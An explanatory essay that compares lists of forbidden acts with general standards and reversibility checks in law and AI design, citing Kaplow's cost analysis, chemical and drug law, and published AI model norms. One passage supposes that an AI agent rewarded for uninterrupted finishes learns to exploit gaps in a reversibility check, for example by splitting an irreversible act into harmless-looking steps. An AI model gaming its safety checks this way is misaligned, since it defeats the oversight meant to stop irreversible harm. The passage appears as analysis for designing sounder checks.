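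A list of permitted acts doesn't solve the problem of context, however. Any sensible list would permit waterworks to buy chlorine.

Another alternative is to forbid acts by their purpose or effect, as the Chemical Weapons Convention and the UK's drug law do. The EU's rules on persistent chemicals similarly cover substances by a property they have, whatever their names. This approach addresses substitution most directly, because people choose a substitute that does the same thing as the original, and a rule about what it does will usually cover both.

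This approach depends on somebody recognising the purpose or effect. That is easy enough for a nerve agent, which has no legitimate use outside research and protection, but much harder for a new bisphenol, whose effects on hormones may take years of research to establish. A manufacturer may be making an honest mistake, so looking at its purpose won't help. A rule against harmful effects gives no guidance to someone who can't tell whether an effect is harmful, and that difficulty is what made a proxy attractive.

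It may therefore be easier to check each significant act beforehand than to list every forbidden one. A person or an automated system would check whether anyone could undo the act, how large its effect could be, and how well anyone understands it. If the act is irreversible, large or poorly understood, it has to wait for confirmation. For example, the designers of an AI agent might forbid it to delete files but forget that saving a new file under an old name destroys the old one. An agent that checks whether it could recover the old contents would stop in both cases.

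Checking whether an action is irreversible doesn't require anyone to have foreseen the particular harm. It can also sometimes catch a person who switches from a forbidden method to an unlisted one. For example, every way to permanently destroy a file is irreversible, including ways nobody has thought of.

But the check depends on accurate answers, and it has the same weaknesses as the reversibility test, including temporary harms, losses from many small steps, and people who confirm requests without reading them. Sometimes nobody can tell whether a harm is reversible without collecting more data. Asking that question would not have revealed that Amazon's hiring algorithm discriminated against women. Someone would first have had to measure whom the algorithm was rejecting and whether they were qualified, though the question might have prompted Amazon to do so.

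A general check can also have gaps that agents learn to exploit. An agent that receives a higher reward for finishing without interruptions may learn to prefer harmful acts that count as reversible under the check, or to split an irreversible act into steps that each look harmless. A firm could do the same to avoid an expensive review. Adding questions, such as whether the act affects other people, would close some of these gaps but make the check slower and more like a list.

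### What lists do well

The strongest argument for lists is based on the effort needed to make decisions. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide the content of a *rule*, such as "no dams above two metres", before people act. They leave the content of a *standard*, such as "no unreasonable damage to the river", for a judge or official to decide afterwards.

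Rules typically cost more to create, because lawmakers have to investigate the subject first. Standards tend to cost more to use, because people have to work out what they mean each time. If an act comes up n times, we can write the total costs as

cost of a rule = cost of creating it + n × cost of looking it up

cost of a standard = cost of creating it + n × cost of interpreting it.

Suppose a list of forbidden works on the river costs 500 to prepare and 1 to consult, while a standard costs 50 to draft and 10 to apply.

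| Number of decisions | Cost of the list | Cost of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 510 | 150 |
| 50 | 550 | 550 |
| 1,000 | 1,500 | 10,050 |

The list costs less than a standard if the authority makes more than 50 decisions. Lawmakers should therefore list acts that happen often and leave rare ones to a standard. By this reasoning, writing detailed rules for an act that may never happen would be wasteful, even if someone had thought of the act.

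These figures leave out the harm each approach allows. Suppose 10% of the proposed works are harmful and the list, with the same gaps as before, misses 5% of the harmful ones if people don't look for the gaps. Suppose also, in the standard's favour, that it catches every harmful proposal. The average loss per decision under the list is then 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 times the loss from one harmful project. Applying the standard costs 9 more per decision. If a harmful project causes a loss of more than 9/0.005 = 1,800, the standard has the lower total cost however many decisions the authority makes.

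If people look for the gaps, every harmful proposal gets through, and the average loss rises to 0.1 times the loss from one project. The standard is then cheaper whenever a harmful project causes a loss of more than 90. Substitution lowers this threshold by a factor of 20, so whether to use a list depends on both how often the act happens and how hard people will try to get around the list.

Kaplow also argues that a law can influence people only if they know what it requires, and that they are more likely to find out when it is cheap to do so. Suppose a farmer planning a pond expects knowing the law to save 4 in penalties. The farmer will consult a list for 1 but won't pay a lawyer 10 to interpret a standard. A standard may therefore protect the river less than a list would, even if it would have produced a better decision in court.

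For the same reason, lists are easy to check. An inspector can tell whether a dam is taller than two metres without agreeing with its owner about what counts as unreasonable, and outsiders can check the inspector's finding.

Lists are also hard to argue around, so people who want to get past one look for an unlisted act. With a standard, they can look for a persuasive argument instead. Suppose an official applying a standard wrongly accepts 10% of the arguments for a harmful dam, and the developer can try 20. If the official judges each one independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. None would work if the law simply forbade dams. A version of this problem arose in 2017, when two English prosecutions for supplying laughing gas failed because the defence argued that it was a medicine and so exempt from the blanket ban. The Court of Appeal rejected that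 argument later that year.

Kaplow distinguishes when a law's content is decided from how detailed the law is. The distinction is useful because people often blame rules for gaps that come from narrow wording. Lawmakers can settle a broad rule in advance, as the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention did when they listed whole families of nerve agents, or leave a very detailed question to a judge. If a list has too many gaps, its drafters may be able to describe broader groups without losing the predictability of a rule.

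### Using a list with a general test

A gap in a list does the most damage when people treat anything unlisted as permitted. The authority can avoid this by applying a general test of purpose, effect or reversibility to unlisted acts, while still using the list to judge familiar acts quickly.

In the example of 1,000 decisions, suppose a list names the familiar acts, both forbidden and permitted, and settles 900 cases. The authority consults the list every time and applies the standard to the other 100. The total cost is

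500 + 50 + 1,000 × 1 + 100 × 10 = 2,550.

This is 1,050 more than using the list alone, but 7,500 less than applying the standard to everything. The saving depends on how much of the work is routine, so an authority that rarely sees the same proposal twice would gain little from the list.

Combining a list of forbidden actions with a test of reversibility leaves fewer gaps than using the list alone. Suppose the list omits 20 of the 400 harmful routes and the test wrongly allows 60. If these errors are independent, about three routes get past both. Someone who picks a route at random then has a 0.75% chance of finding one of them, and someone who checks 50 routes has a 33% chance, compared with 94% for the list alone. But the errors may not be independent. People writing a list may overlook temporary harms that look mild, which the test allows for the same reason, and in the worst case all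 20 routes would remain open. Even if only three remain open, a thorough search will find one, so the authority still needs a rule about purpose or effect for people who are determined to do harm.

Absolute prohibitions best suit acts that are severe, easy to describe and hardly ever justified. Preventing these acts in every case does little harm, and people who want to do them often have strong reasons to argue for exceptions. Acts that are harmful only in some circumstances are better left to judgement. For unfamiliar acts, the most useful default question is whether they can be undone, because irreversibility is a reason to pause before anyone has worked out what the harm would be.

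Some AI developers have published norms with a similar structure. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude lists a few things the model must never do, such as helping people make weapons capable of mass casualties. Claude is supposed to keep to these limits even when presented with a seemingly compelling argument for crossing them. Anthropic leaves most other decisions to Claude's judgement, and tells it to consider how reversible a harm would be and to take particular care to avoid outcomes that humanity couldn't recover from. OpenAI's Model Spec also combines fixed prohibitions with guidance on limiting side effects when a model acts on its own. Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave and aren't evidence that the models behave that way.

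The division between the list and the test should also change with experience. When an authority has applied a standard to the same kind of act many times, it has already done most of the investigation that a rule requires, and it can save money by writing the answer down as a rule. The UK did this with laughing gas in November 2023, when the government added it by name to the ordinary list of controlled drugs after seven years of dealing with it under the blanket ban.
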